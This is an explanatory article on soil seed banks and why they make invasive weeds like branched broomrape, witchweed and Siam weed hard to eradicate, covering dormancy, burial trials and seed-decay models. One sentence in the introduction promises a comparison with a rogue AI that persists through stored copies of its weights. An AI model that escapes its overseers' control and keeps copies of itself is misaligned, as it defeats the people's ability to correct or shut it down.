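# Soil seed banks and dormant propagules as obstacles to eradicating invasive plants

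## What a soil seed bank is and why killing the plants is not enough

A soil seed bank is the stock of living, ungerminated seeds in and on the soil of a site. Most vegetated ground has one. Herbicide, mowing and hand-pulling, the usual ways to remove an invasive plant, kill the plants but leave most of the seeds beneath them alive. University of Nevada, Reno Extension warns landowners that a weed that has gone to seed even once in recent years is probably still present as live seed, even if no mature plants are visible, and that the seeds of some noxious weeds live for 20 years or longer.

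It is hard to guess from the surface how many seeds the soil holds. *Rapid and High Seed Germination and Large Soil Seed Bank of Senecio aquaticus* reports 20,000 to 60,000 germinable seeds of all species per square metre in the topsoil of managed grassland. About 3 per cent were marsh ragwort (*Senecio aquaticus*), which amounts to more than 1,000 seeds per square metre, or more than ten million per hectare. These seeds would remain in the soil even if a farmer pulled out every ragwort plant.

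In this field, eradication means removing every individual of a species, including dormant ones, from an area that the species is unlikely to recolonise. *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* (2007), a summary from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), treats eradication as complete only when all plants and all viable seeds are gone. Extirpation means removing every individual from one site, so eradication requires extirpation at every site. A propagule is any part of an organism that can start a new population, such as a seed, an egg or a cyst (a toughened case with eggs inside). Some animal pests survive as dormant eggs, which raise much the same difficulty as weed seeds. The discussion ends by examining whether stored, restartable copies of an AI model's weights (the file of learned numbers needed to run it) create the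 same timing problem for anyone trying to eliminate a rogue AI, meaning an AI system operating outside the control of the people responsible for it.

### Dormant seeds and waiting seeds

Seed biologists call a seed dormant only when some property of the seed prevents germination, even though conditions would otherwise allow growth. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers any seed that sits in the ground without sprouting. Thompson and Ooi (2010), in *To germinate or not to germinate*, quote the botanists Carol and Jerry Baskin on the distinction. A seed in a paper bag on a laboratory shelf lacks water, and a seed in the mud of a lake bed lacks oxygen or light, so in both cases the surroundings prevent germination. The Baskins' working test, as *From oversight to insight* gives it, is that a seed is dormant if it cannot germinate within 30 days under any combination of normal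 temperature, light and other physical conditions.

Quiescence and dormancy have different mechanisms. Gerna, Chadelaud and colleagues (2025), in *Dormancy and reactivation of the seed and its microbiome*, describe how a ripening seed of most species dries to about 10 per cent water, the contents of its cells stiffen into a kind of glass, and its metabolism almost stops. They call this state quiescence. Water softens the glass and metabolism restarts, so a seed that was only quiescent germinates promptly. A seed with physiological dormancy also takes up water and keeps a basic metabolism running, but it does not germinate because the hormone abscisic acid, which blocks germination, outweighs the gibberellins, which promote it. An outside cue, often a period of winter cold, has to shift that balance. In other species, seeds are dormant because a hard coat keeps water out or because the embryo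 is not fully grown when the seed is shed.

Non-dormant seeds may need things other than water before they germinate. Marsh ragwort germinates poorly in the dark, and seeds buried for two years germinated as well as fresh ones. The ragwort paper says that covered seeds "become dormant", but its results suggest that, by the Baskins' definition, the seeds were not dormant and only lacked light. The seeds of broomrapes, which are parasites of other plants, also need the root of a host.

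According to *The natural history of soil seed banks of arable land* (2006), many buried weed seeds go in and out of dormancy every year as the soil warms and cools, so the same seed can be dormant in one season and ready to germinate in another. Turning the soil brings seeds that are ready to germinate up to the light, where they sprout and a crew clearing the site can kill them. Dormant seeds in the same soil don't sprout, and the crew has no way of seeing that they are there.

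### Transient and persistent seed banks

Seed persistence, or how long seeds stay alive in the soil, varies widely between species. The usual classification, which ClimEx Handbook's *The soil seed bank (buried seed pool)* takes from a 1997 scheme by Ken Thompson and colleagues, has three classes, divided at one year and five years. Some ecologists prefer to count germination seasons, because a seed can be more than a year old and have had only one real chance to germinate. *Effect of Rudbeckia laciniata invasion on soil seed banks* uses that version and adds the approximate depth at which the seeds of each class lie.

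| Class | Time alive in the soil | Counted in germination seasons | Where the seeds lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | Under 1 year | Live through only one | Surface soil |
| Short-term persistent | 1 to 5 years | Alive until at least the second | Mostly the upper layer |
| Long-term persistent | Over 5 years | Alive until at least the sixth | Upper and lower layers alike |

*Rudbeckia laciniata*, a tall North American coneflower that invades European meadows, shows how the type of seed bank can affect control. The vast majority of its seeds lay in the upper layer of soil, which suggests a short-term seed bank. According to the paper, regular mowing should therefore work within a fairly short time. Depth is only indirect evidence of the seeds' age, though.

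The classes are convenient but crude. *Physically, physiologically and conceptually hidden* argues that they ignore real variation in persistence times and are hard to use for prediction. The top class is the least helpful for eradication because it groups species whose seeds die after six years with species whose seeds last for decades, and a programme has to budget very differently for the two.

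### Why plants spread germination over years

A seed that stays in the ground when it could be growing is not wasted, because of how populations multiply from year to year. The ecologist Dan Cohen published the classic model of this in 1966. For example, an annual plant might grow in a place where four years in five are good and the fifth brings a drought. Each seed that germinates leaves ten new seeds in a good year and none in a drought. Of the seeds that stay in the soil, 80 per cent survive to the next year.

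If every seed germinates at the first opportunity, the population grows tenfold in each good year, but the first drought wipes it out. If half the seeds germinate each year instead, the population multiplies by 5.4 in a good year (half the seeds yield ten each, and 80 per cent of the other half survive) and falls to 0.4 of its size in a drought. Over four good years and one drought, it still grows about 340-fold. If a fraction *g* of the seeds germinates, each of those leaves *Y* seeds, and a fraction *s* of the rest survives, the yearly multiplier is *gY* + (1 − *g*)*s*. Total growth is the product of the yearly multipliers, so a single zero wipes out the population however good the other years were. With these numbers the best value of *g* is about 0.78, close to the share of good years, so even when four years in five are good, the plant does best if about a fifth of its seeds stay dormant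 each year.

Ecologists call the spreading of germination over time bet-hedging. *Inconsistent relationships detected between seed size, shape and persistence* points out that different years favour different genotypes, and that a seed bank built up over many years keeps a mixture of them. According to *The Relevance of a Physiological-Stage Approach*, dormancy spreads germination in two ways. A required cue, such as winter chilling, ties germination to the right season. Individual seeds also differ in how deeply dormant they are, which spreads germination further because some seeds respond to a cue that others do not. Desert annuals survive droughts this way, and *Regeneration Strategies in Seed Plants* describes similar behaviour in rainforest pioneers, whose seeds lie in the soil until a falling tree opens a gap.

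A control programme that kills every plant before it seeds has the same effect on the population as a run of bad years. In the worked example, 40 per cent of the seeds remain after each such year, so a hectare that began with ten million seeds would still hold about a thousand after ten years.

### Seed banks and invasiveness

If a persistent seed bank helps a population survive bad years in its native range, it might also help a species establish itself somewhere new. The largest test of this idea comes from Gioria, Carta and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent soil seed banks promote naturalisation and invasiveness in flowering plants*. They examined whether each of 2,350 species had become naturalised, meaning that it maintains self-sustaining populations outside its native range. For those that had, they also examined whether the species had become invasive, meaning that it has spread from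 where it first arrived.

The seed bank data came from GloSSBank, a global database of soil seed bank studies. The researchers used only records from each species' native range, so that differences in how long species had been abroad would not distort the comparison. The regions where each species has naturalised came from the Global Naturalized Alien Flora database, and its invasive status came from published papers, floras and other databases. The statistical models accounted for related species tending to resemble each other.

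Species able to form a persistent seed bank were about twice as likely to have naturalised as species with only transient ones, and they had done so in more regions. Among the 1,253 naturalised species, those with persistent seed banks were also more likely to be invasive. Seed density, the number of seeds per square metre, was also associated with success, as expected, because persistent seed banks tend to be denser. To separate the two effects, Gioria and colleagues fitted a second kind of model that puts effects on a common scale. In this model, persistence was the only predictor with a consistent and fairly strong direct effect on naturalisation. Density was a weaker predictor, probably because it varies so much between places and years. Seed mass and dormancy predicted little. The result for dormancy makes sense because non-dormant seeds can also stay alive for years if they never meet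 the right conditions.

The study's results call for some caution because it counted a species as persistent if even one record showed persistence. Common, much-studied plants therefore had more chances to qualify than obscure ones, and common plants also reach new regions more often. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Characteristics of the soil seed bank of invasive and non-invasive plants* (Gioria, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019), compared invasive species with non-invasive relatives in the same genus. The invaders were more likely to form persistent seed banks in their native range, but the difference disappeared abroad. The researchers interpreted this to mean that persistence helps a plant establish in a new region but may do less for its later spread. Either way, the plants that eradication programmes face are more likely than the average plant to have long-lived seeds.

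### What eradication requires

An eradication programme has to find every infested site, stop all seed production, exhaust the seed bank, keep the species from spreading or returning, and then show that it is gone. The seed bank makes each of these tasks harder. Panetta (2007), in *Evaluation of weed eradication programs*, divides the work into delimitation, containment and extirpation, whereas Knapp (2018) asks whether a programme can detect all individuals, remove them all and outpace reproduction.

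Delimitation means finding the full extent of an invasion, which is difficult when a patch exists only as seed and surveyors have no plants to see. Larger infestations are also much harder to eradicate. In the Californian record that EPPO cites, infestations under one hectare were almost always eradicated, but only about 30 per cent of those between 1 and 100 hectares were, and about a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000 hectares. If the total infested area keeps growing year after year, Panetta takes this as evidence that the weed is escaping from known sites and that nobody has yet found its limits.

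Stopping seed production requires finding and killing each new plant before it matures. Seedlings are small and easy to miss, and Knapp warns that missed plants that reproduce can force an eradication effort to start over. Entomologists can release sterile males to disrupt an insect's breeding, but there is no equivalent method for weeds.

Exhausting the seed bank mostly requires repeating control work for long enough. A single baiting programme can eliminate rodents, but stored seed commits a weed programme to anything from one year to several decades of control (Invasive Species Council, *Tallying eradications in Australia*). *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes* (Panetta, Cacho and colleagues, 2011) tracks this stage by classing sites as active, where plants are still being found, or monitored, where nobody has found a plant for at least 12 months. If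 plants reappear at a monitored site, it returns to active status, which is called reversion.

Meanwhile, the seeds must not spread. Crews walking through infested ground can carry seed out on their boots and equipment, so they need strict hygiene rules. Keeping out new seed from elsewhere matters even more. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* ranks the ability to prevent further entry above both the extent of the invasion and the longevity of the seeds as a condition of success.

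The last step in eradication is to show that the plant is absent. Before declaring a site clear, a programme requires a set number of years without a detection, called the monitoring period. Programmes generally claim eradication once this period equals or exceeds the life of the seeds, but Panetta notes that estimates of seed life are often very uncertain. Managers may be unwilling to declare success if they even suspect that a seed bank remains.

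All this has to succeed at every site. If a programme has 100 sites and an independent 99 per cent chance of eliminating the weed at each, its chance of clearing all 100 is only about 37 per cent.

Unlike eradication, control to a low level aims only to keep damage below a tolerable threshold. An undiscovered patch reduces yield a little. A few plants can set seed every year as long as the killing roughly keeps pace, and nobody has to prove that the soil is empty of seeds. The seed bank still matters because, as FAO notes in its guidance on weed seed banks, seeds carried over from earlier years can buffer the effects of control and so maintain the weed problem. Because this approach tolerates surviving plants, spending on control never stops unless a biological control agent suppresses them instead.

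Containment means trying to keep a weed inside a boundary. *A review and refinement of the concept of containment* argues that, because seeds cross boundaries, a containment programme must be able to extirpate outbreaks on the far side. It concludes that many infestations are no easier to contain than to eradicate. Australia nevertheless turned to containment for branched broomrape after abandoning an eradication programme that had cost $45 million.

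## How long seeds stay alive in the soil

Once a programme has stopped plants from setting seed, its length depends on how fast the seeds already in the soil disappear. This varies widely between species. *The factors influencing weed seed longevity in buried packet trials* (Brooks, Warren and Brazier, 2023) reports that at one research site in Queensland, no neem seeds were alive after 18 months, but some prickly acacia seeds were still alive after 13 years.

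### What kills buried seeds and what protects them

Seeds age even while they are inactive. Enzymes and free radicals (reactive molecules that damage cells) slowly break down the seed's tissues, and work faster in warm, moist conditions, according to PIRSA's *Compendium of branched broomrape research* (2014), a collection of studies from the South Australian eradication programme. Fungi and bacteria rot seeds, particularly once the coat begins to fail. Insects, mice and other animals eat them.

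Germination also removes seeds from the seed bank, and often kills them. A seedling that starts too deep uses up its food reserves before it reaches the light. In the Queensland trials, Brooks and colleagues never recovered a living yellow oleander seed from packets buried 2.5 or 10 cm deep, because the seeds had germinated inside the packets. Fewer than 5 per cent of buried neem seeds were alive after three months, compared with more than half of those on the surface.

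Burial has the opposite effect on parthenium weed. Fewer than 1 per cent of its seeds on the surface lived for a year, but 37 per cent of those at 2.5 cm did, and 12 per cent were still alive after five years. Buried seeds of species that need light to germinate, such as marsh ragwort, do not germinate in the dark soil. Deeper burial does not always prolong survival, though, as broomrape seeds at one South Australian site died faster at 10 cm than at 5 cm.

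A hard, waterproof coat helps the seeds of many legumes persist, including those of prickly acacia. The researchers had to nick the coats of the prickly acacia seeds they dug up to make them germinate. They did the same with mesquite, another legume, but all its buried seeds were dead within four years. Dry, cool soil also prolongs seed life by slowing ageing.

Broomrape seeds germinate only after exposure to a chemical signal from the roots of a host. When PIRSA researchers placed seeds beside canola roots, about half germinated, whereas none did without a plant. A farmer who keeps hosts out of a field therefore prevents new broomrape plants but leaves the old seeds in the ground.

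### Burial trials

The most direct way to measure persistence is to bury a known number of seeds and dig some up at intervals. The botanist William Beal began the most famous trial in 1879, at what is now Michigan State University, to find out how long the seeds of farmers' weeds could survive in the soil. According to MSUToday's *MSU plant biologists shed light on 144-year-old seedy mystery* (2023), he filled each of 20 glass bottles with sand and 50 seeds of each of 23 species, then buried them with their mouths slanting down so that water would not collect. Beal planned to dig up a bottle every five years, but his successors lengthened the interval to ten years in 1920 and to 20 in 1980. The four bottles still in the ground should keep the trial going until 2100.

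Most of the species in Beal's seed viability experiment lost all viability within the first 60 years. The main exception was mullein (*Verbascum*). *The 120‐yr period for Dr. Beal's seed viability experiment* (Telewski and Zeevaart, 2002) reports that half the mullein seeds germinated after 120 years. A single seed of a mallow, *Malva rotundifolia*, also germinated, but only after six weeks of cold, so a test without the cold treatment would have counted it as dead. In April 2021 researchers dug up the 16th bottle, and 20 of its 50 mullein seeds germinated after 141 years in the ground. DNA tests identified 19 as moth mullein and one as a hybrid between moth mullein and common mullein. Beal had recorded only common mullein, so there must have been a mix-up when he prepared the bottles.

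The drop from 25 seeds to 20 is small enough to be chance. Samples of 50 are also too small to detect rare survivors reliably. If one in a thousand seeds of another species were still alive, a sample of 50 would contain no live seeds about 95% of the time. Beal's seeds were also kept in sand and glass, out of reach of animals and ploughs, so the experiment shows that mullein seeds can survive a long time, but not how many would do so in a field.

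Modern trials hold seeds in mesh packets, which let in water and microbes. Brooks and Setter (2012), in *Soil seed bank longevity information for weed eradication target species*, report a trial of Siam weed (*Chromolaena odorata*), a tropical shrub that Queensland was then trying to eradicate. In 2000, researchers near South Johnstone set out packets of 50 local seeds on the surface and at depths of 2 and 10 cm. After five years, 1.5 per cent of the seeds were alive, and after seven years none were.

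Mesh packets keep out many of the animals that would eat loose seeds, which makes seeds seem to last longer. They also crowd seeds together, which may help fungi spread and make seeds seem to die sooner. A trial also covers only the seed lot and soils the researchers chose.

Seed for trials is also hard to get, because field crews destroy the plants that would provide it. In *Issues and solutions for researching weed eradication target species*, Brooks and Setter describe trials that need 15,000 seeds of each invasive rainforest shrub species and allow for up to 24 retrievals. Their only local seed for one of these shrubs, *Miconia nervosa*, came from 99 berries on six plants.

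Even a large trial can't rule out a few survivors. When the Queensland researchers tested a weed at four depths, they recovered about 3,200 seeds at each retrieval. If all of them were dead, the true survival rate could still be nearly one in a thousand (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). On a hectare that started with ten million living seeds, that rate would leave about 9,000 alive.

### Field records and soil samples

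Programmes can also estimate persistence from their own field records. If no plant has set seed at a site and no seed has arrived from elsewhere, every new seedling must have come from the seed bank. At a small Queensland infestation of miconia (*Miconia calvescens*), an invasive rainforest tree, crews removed the mature trees in 2001 and were still finding seedlings in 2011. On Raiatea in French Polynesia, miconia seeds from soil samples germinated 16 years after the local seed-bearing trees were removed.

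These records cover real infestations, but they depend on crews finding every plant that sets seed. They can also make seeds look longer-lived than they are. Miconia seedlings may grow very slowly in the shade, and crews revisit most areas only about every two years, so a small plant found today may have germinated several years ago.

Records from a young programme can underestimate how long seeds survive. In *Progress in the eradication of Miconia calvescens from Australia*, Brooks and Erbacher tracked 1,141 one-hectare areas. More than 91 per cent of reappearances in clear areas came within the first five years of absence, and only two came after more than eight years. However, fewer than 100 of the areas had been clear for nine years or more by June 2021, so late reappearances may be rare partly because few areas had been clear long enough to have one.

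At one of the first Siam weed sites in Queensland, researchers estimated 9,050 seeds per square metre from the seedlings that emerged in soil samples taken after the weed's discovery in 1994. Seven years later the estimate was 12.5, and after 12 years no seeds germinated. These results agree well with the burial trial.

Other seed banks are much patchier. At a stream infested with limnocharis, a water plant, researchers sieved 40 soil samples in each year of sampling. They found 358 seeds in 2005, 1,252 in 2006 and only 8 in 2010, with no confirmed seed production since 2003. The count rose in 2006 because the samples hit richer patches or were sorted more thoroughly, not because the seed bank had grown. As a seed bank shrinks, most samples contain no seeds, and Brooks and Erbacher consider miconia's seed bank "impossible to sample at low densities".

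### Ageing seeds in the laboratory

Managers may have to decide how to respond to a new weed long before a burial trial can finish. The controlled ageing test gives a quick estimate of how long its seeds survive in the soil. Technicians let the seeds take up a little moisture, then hold them at 45°C and 60 per cent humidity. Over several months they remove batches and test how many seeds still germinate. The result is the P50, the number of days until germination falls to half its starting level.

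In *Seed Persistence in the Field May Be Predicted by Laboratory-Controlled Aging*, Long, Panetta and colleagues (2008) linked these values to persistence in the field. On their scale, a P50 below 20 days indicates less than a year in the soil, 20 to 50 days indicates one to three years, and more than 50 days indicates over three years, which is again too broad a range to plan by.

The test often puts a weed in roughly the right class, but some of its errors are large. In *Estimating tropical weed seed longevity with a laboratory test*, Brooks, Brazier and Warren got P50 values of 109 and 89 days from one seed lot of calotrope, a tropical shrub, which would class its seeds as long-lived. Two earlier studies had found 29 and 19 days, and in a burial trial no calotrope seeds were alive after 18 months. A seed lot of leucaena, a legume, had a P50 of 69 days in one run and more than 203 in the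 next. The researchers warn against relying on the test alone. It measures how well seeds resist heat and moisture but doesn't account for burial depth, soil type or soil microbes.

Seed size and shape can also help predict whether a seed bank is persistent, though not how many years it lasts. Small, round seeds work their way into the soil more easily than large or flat ones, and *Inconsistent relationships detected between seed size, shape and persistence for different plant functional groups* found that, among 392 plants of central Europe, they were also more likely to persist. In grasses and their relatives, only shape mattered, and earlier studies in Australia and South Africa found no relationship.

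### The broomrape trials

Branched broomrape shows how widely estimates of seed survival can differ for a single weed. When the South Australian programme began in 1999, it had little information beyond an unsourced figure of 13 years. Its ageing test gave a P50 of 39 days, which suggested that the seeds would last one to three years. The P50 came from only one of three runs, because the other two gave very poor results for unknown reasons. The programme's burial trials soon contradicted the one-to-three-year estimate, as more than half the seeds were alive after three years.

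The first burial trial began in 2003, with steel-mesh packets at two sites. A 2009 analysis found little change for several years at one site, followed by a rapid fall, and an earlier decline at the other. It projected that fewer than 1 per cent of the seeds would be viable after ten years, but the figures came largely from germination tests. The laboratory began staining ungerminated seeds to see which were alive only after 2006, so the earlier counts included dormant seeds among the dead.

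The statistician Ray Correll repeated the analysis in 2011 using only viability data and got different results. After eight years, 78 to 86 per cent of the seeds at Site 1 were still alive, although the higher figure came almost entirely from one packet. At Site 2, about 15 per cent were alive at 5 cm and 6 per cent at 10 cm. Correll projected that survival at Site 2 would fall below 1 per cent after 10 years at 10 cm and after 17 years at 5 cm. Site 1 showed no clear decline from which to make a projection.

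Results from a third site, set up in 2008, fell between those from the other two. The team photographed and counted the seeds before burying them, so it could account for nearly all of them later. Viability held steady for about three years but had dropped by around half after five. More than 85 per cent of the seeds were still in their packets, so most of the losses were seeds that had died in place without germinating or being eaten by animals.

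PIRSA researchers could not explain why the sites differed so much. The first two trials had used different packets and weed control, and possibly different seed. To test whether conditions at Site 2 killed seeds, the team moved some packets there from the third site for a year, but those seeds survived about as well as the ones left behind. The team also measured how strongly the soil repelled water. Site 1 had the least repellent soil of the three, which counted against the idea that repellency had kept its seeds dry. Soil microbes remained a possible cause.

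Seeds kept in laboratory bottles suggest that survival can stay high for years and then drop abruptly. They stayed fully viable for seven or eight years, but about half were dead after nine or ten years and 90 per cent after about eleven. The programme's rule of 12 clear years might have been long enough at Site 1 if survival there was going to drop in a similar way, but otherwise it could have been far too short.

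### A simple model of decline

The simplest model of a shrinking seed bank assumes that the same fraction of seeds remains each year. If *N*₀ is the number of seeds at the start and *s* is yearly survival, the number expected after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ · *s*ᵗ

Here *s* covers every kind of loss, including germination, and the formula assumes that no new seeds arrive. The Siam weed results fit the formula fairly well. Both the burial trial and the soil samples imply that roughly 40 per cent of the seeds remained each year.

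If a site has a million seeds and the number halves every year, about a thousand remain after ten years, and the expected number after about 20 years is one. Across many such sites, some would then have two or three seeds left and others none, and the chance that a given site has at least one is 1 − 1/*e*, or 63 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure that none is left, a programme has to wait until the expected number falls to about 0.01, which takes between 26 and 27 years.

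The wait depends much more on yearly survival than on the number of seeds. Ten million seeds instead of one million would add only a little over three years when the number halves annually. The effect of changing *s* is far greater:

| Seeds remaining each year | Years until one seed is expected, from a million | Years until a 99% chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 27 |
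| 80% | 62 | 83 |
| 90% | 131 | 175 |

### Why the last seeds set the length of a programme

Real seed banks often depart from this curve. In the broomrape trials, losses at some sites were small for years and then rapid. A constant rate fitted to the early years would greatly overestimate how long those seeds survive, and one fitted to the later decline would underestimate it. Weather and disturbance also change the rate from year to year. For example, more miconia seedlings emerged in Queensland after Cyclone Yasi.

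For an eradication programme, the most serious departure from a constant death rate comes from differences between seeds. Some have thicker coats, deeper dormancy or a safer position in the soil. The vulnerable seeds die first, so durable seeds make up a growing share of those left, and the decline slows. This slowing can be almost impossible to see in early results.

For example, suppose that 99 per cent of the million seeds halve in number every year, while the other 1 per cent decline by only 20 per cent a year. After five years, 3.4 per cent of the seeds are alive, compared with 3.1 per cent if all of them were short-lived. Few burial trials could detect that difference. By year ten, however, the longer-lived seeds make up just over half of the survivors, and about 115 of them are left after 20 years. It takes about 62 years, rather than 27, to reach a 99 per cent chance that no seeds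 remain.

Seeds live about a year and a half on average in both cases. A farmer who only wants fewer weeds next season can plan by that average, since most of the seeds will soon be gone. But an eradication programme has to outlast the longest-lived seeds, even when they are too rare to show up in a trial.

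## How control work empties the seed bank, and how one missed plant refills it

A soil seed bank works much like a bank account. Deposits are the seeds that plants shed on the site and any that arrive from elsewhere. Withdrawals are the seeds that die, germinate or succumb to a treatment meant to destroy them. If a fraction *s* of the seeds remains from one year to the next and *D* new seeds arrive in the meantime, the number next year is

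*N*(*t* + 1) = *s* · *N*(*t*) + *D*

The decay model assumed that *D* was zero. Control crews try to keep it there, and some of their methods also lower *s*.

One plant that sheds seed late in the control work can undo years of progress. If a site starts with a million seeds and the number halves every year, about 30 seeds remain after 15 years, and the expected number falls to one at about year 20. If one missed plant sheds 10,000 seeds in year 15, the seed bank becomes as large as it was more than eight years earlier. The expected number then falls to one at about year 28, and it takes 35 years instead of 27 to reach a 99 per cent chance that no seeds remain.

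The same plant would have done far less harm earlier on:

| Year in which the plant sheds 10,000 seeds | Seeds already in the soil | Delay to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 10 days |
| 5 | 31,000 | 5 months |
| 10 | 980 | 3.5 years |
| 15 | 30 | 8.4 years |
| 20 | 1 | 13 years |

A programme can therefore least afford to miss a plant near the end, when there are hardly any left to find.

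Seeds brought in from outside also refill the seed bank, so programmes quarantine infested land. Witchweed (*Striga asiatica*, called red witchweed in Australia) is a parasite of corn, sorghum, sugarcane and other grasses. Smith, Birch and Vitelli (2025), in *Ding Dong the Witch Is (Nearly) Dead*, report that it spread around Mackay, Queensland, mainly in transported soil. In the United States, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) restricts the movement of soil, hay, root crops and used farm machinery out of witchweed-infested areas. South Australian crews fighting branched broomrape used a seed-killing disinfectant to wash vehicles leaving infested paddocks.

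### Killing plants before they seed

Each seedling that emerges takes one seed out of the bank, but it may add thousands more if a crew doesn't kill it in time. Siam weed takes at least four months to mature, according to Panetta and colleagues, so crews have a reasonable chance of finding it before then. Red witchweed is very hard to see until it flowers, and it sets seed about two weeks later, so surveyors at Mackay searched infested paddocks every 5 to 14 days, along lines 2 to 3 metres apart. They walked about 385 km a fortnight, according to Plant Health Australia's *Eradication of red witchweed on track*.

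Even that would be too slow for branched broomrape. PIRSA's *Branched Broomrape Eradication Program 1992-2011*, an official history, calls spraying emerged plants futile because they set seed within a few days and neither herbicide nor pine oil reliably stopped them.

The seed bank can stop shrinking even if very few plants escape control. Suppose that, at the site where the number of seeds halves every year, one seed in ten germinates annually and each mature plant sheds 10,000 seeds. If just one seedling in 2,000 survives to shed seed, the new seeds replace those lost that year. The crew can miss more than one seedling in 2,000, because many die naturally, but the margin is still small.

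Killing a plant after its seeds have formed may achieve little. Setter and Campbell's *Impact of foliar herbicides on germination and viability of Siam weed* found that spraying in the field had no significant effect on the viability of seeds already on the plant. In a later trial, reported in Patane, Setter and Graham's *Effect of foliar herbicides on the germination and viability of Siam weed*, the herbicide fluroxypyr cut the germination of mature seeds by 88 per cent. Even so, if 1,200 of the 10,000 seeds in the year-15 example survived, they would set the programme back by more than five years. Witchweed crews in the Carolinas pull up plants in seed by hand, seal them in plastic bags and destroy the seeds with heat, microwaves or fumigant.

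### Keeping hosts away from parasitic weeds

A parasitic weed cannot set seed without a host, so a programme can also keep new seed out of the soil by removing the host plants. This was the main method against branched broomrape, which does not grow on cereals. A farmer who sowed wheat and sprayed the broadleaved weeds left the broomrape no host. Control was harder in pasture because herbicides that killed the host weeds also tended to kill the legumes farmers wanted to keep. Panetta and colleagues found that most reversions happened while paddocks were in pasture.

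Removing hosts can also drain the seed bank if the timing is right. The best time is after the broomrape has attached to the host's roots but before its flowering stems emerge, because the parasite then dies with its host. PIRSA researchers learned to predict this period from autumn rainfall and daily temperatures. It lasted only a couple of weeks, when local contractors were busy with their usual work, so the programme hired aeroplanes and helicopters to spray the large areas that needed it. When the programme ended, broomrape was still flowering in 11.5 per cent of known infested paddocks, above the target of 8 per cent.

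If hosts are absent all year, the seed bank shrinks only as fast as seeds die naturally. In a trial at Mackay, 28 per cent of red witchweed seeds were still viable after three years in soil researchers kept bare with herbicide. Seeds of some parasitic weeds may survive much longer. In the 2010 Weed Science Society of America article *50-Year War Against Witchweed May Be Nearing Its Final Skirmish*, federal weed manager Alan Tasker mentions seeds that lay dormant in a fallow field for 50 years, then sprouted when a farmer planted their preferred host. Tasker does not name the species or explain how anyone ruled out newer seed, so this is weak evidence that witchweed seeds last that long.

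### Triggering germination where there is no host

A quicker way to empty the seed bank is to make the seeds germinate without a host nearby. After one to two weeks of conditioning in the soil, witchweed seeds germinate in response to strigolactones, chemicals released by host roots. Each seedling then has only a few days to attach to a root before its food runs out. If something else triggers germination and no suitable root is nearby, the seedling dies, a process weed scientists call suicidal germination.

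Ethylene, the gas that ripens fruit, is one such trigger. Crews inject it into the soil with a hand-held tool or a tractor. Another is a false host, a crop such as cotton or soybean whose roots make witchweed seeds germinate but cannot support the seedlings. A true host also works if someone destroys every witchweed plant before it seeds. At Mackay, crews planted rows of corn among the soybeans to reveal any remaining live seeds, since witchweed can emerge on corn but not on soybean. They had to check the corn every 5 to 10 days.

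APHIS's *Witchweed Eradication Program in North and South Carolina* (2020) lists how much of the seed bank each treatment removes. The figures seem to be for one season, because they agree well with the Mackay trials, which ran for several years. After four annual treatments there, 3 per cent of seeds were still viable under soybean, 0.3 per cent under sorghum and none with ethylene. The table shows the Mackay results as yearly rates and gives estimates, based on the Carolina rates, of how long each method would take to clear a site with a million seeds.

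| Treatment | Seeds left after a season (Carolinas) | Seeds left each year (Mackay) | Years until a 99% chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene | 10% | None viable after four years | 8 |
| Cotton, a false host | 10% | Not reported | 8 |
| Sorghum, a true host | 30% | 23% | 15 |
| Soybean, a false host | 45% | 42% | 23 |
| Bare or fallow ground | 70% | 65% | 52 |

Ethylene can apparently work faster. Panetta and colleagues cite a 1992 review by the witchweed researcher R. E. Eplee, which reported that ethylene, together with measures to stop reproduction, could eradicate an infestation in about three years. At the Carolina kill rate of 90 per cent per treatment, three annual treatments would leave one seed in a thousand. Eradication in three years would therefore require a fairly small seed bank, more than one treatment a year or a higher kill rate.

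The gas or the roots also have to reach the seeds. The 90 per cent figure depends on correct application in soil that is warm and moist enough. Deep seeds are harder to reach and live longer. Smith and colleagues cite a burial study in which witchweed seeds survived for up to 14 years at 152 cm, but for less than nine years at 30 cm.

Branched broomrape seeds do not respond to ethylene, so this method was not available in South Australia. Researchers there looked into false hosts and sacrificial host crops, but problems with cost or reliability kept the programme from adopting either. For a time they had hopes for the fumigant dazomet, often sold as Basamid. At low concentrations, the gas it releases made broomrape seeds germinate in laboratory dishes. In soil, however, PIRSA researchers saw no seeds germinate after treatment.

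### Fumigation and soil drenches

Fumigants kill seeds whether or not they are ready to germinate. Methyl bromide, which crews apply under plastic sheeting, was the broomrape programme's first choice, and it eradicated the infestation that started the programme in 1992. But it damages the ozone layer and costs about AUD 20,000 per hectare. Fumigating all 7,450 hectares of known infestations in 2008 would have cost about AUD 149 million, when the programme was spending about AUD 4 million a year.

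Rocky roadsides were also a problem because contractors had to crush the rock to gravel before they could fumigate. The programme gave up on this after surveyors found kilometres of infested verge, and it stopped large-scale use of methyl bromide in 2007. Managers still hoped to resume fumigation once the infested area had fallen to about 200 hectares, when treating it would have cost roughly one year's budget. Panetta and colleagues estimated that this could shorten a 50-year programme by 20 years.

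Dazomet and pine oil were cheaper. In 2008 the programme treated 330 hectares with one or the other for AUD 1.192 million, or about AUD 3,600 per hectare. In field research, dazomet reduced broomrape seed by up to 75 per cent and pine oil by only 30 per cent. If half the seeds remain each year without treatment, a 75 per cent reduction saves two years and a 30 per cent reduction saves about six months. If 80 per cent remain each year, the first saves about six years and the second about a year and a half. In general, killing a fraction *k* of the seeds saves ln(1 − *k*) / ln(*s*) years, where *s* is the fraction that remains each year without treatment, so these treatments save the most time on the seeds that last longest.

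Both products had trouble reaching the seeds. Crews applied 20,000 litres of dilute pine oil per hectare, but it wetted only the top 10 to 15 mm of soil. Dazomet comes as granules that release a toxic gas when they react with water. Farmers who use it normally irrigate, but most of the broomrape land was dry and unirrigated. After a winter trial at 10 to 12°C, PIRSA researchers concluded that dazomet did not effectively destroy the seed bank, possibly because the soil was too cold and dry for the granules to release enough gas.

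The dose may also have been too low. PIRSA researchers estimated from a container trial that killing 99 per cent of the seeds would take 675 kg of dazomet product per hectare, while several field trials used 120 kg. Those seeds were exposed for only a week in the container trial, however, and longer exposure might have killed more of them at lower doses.

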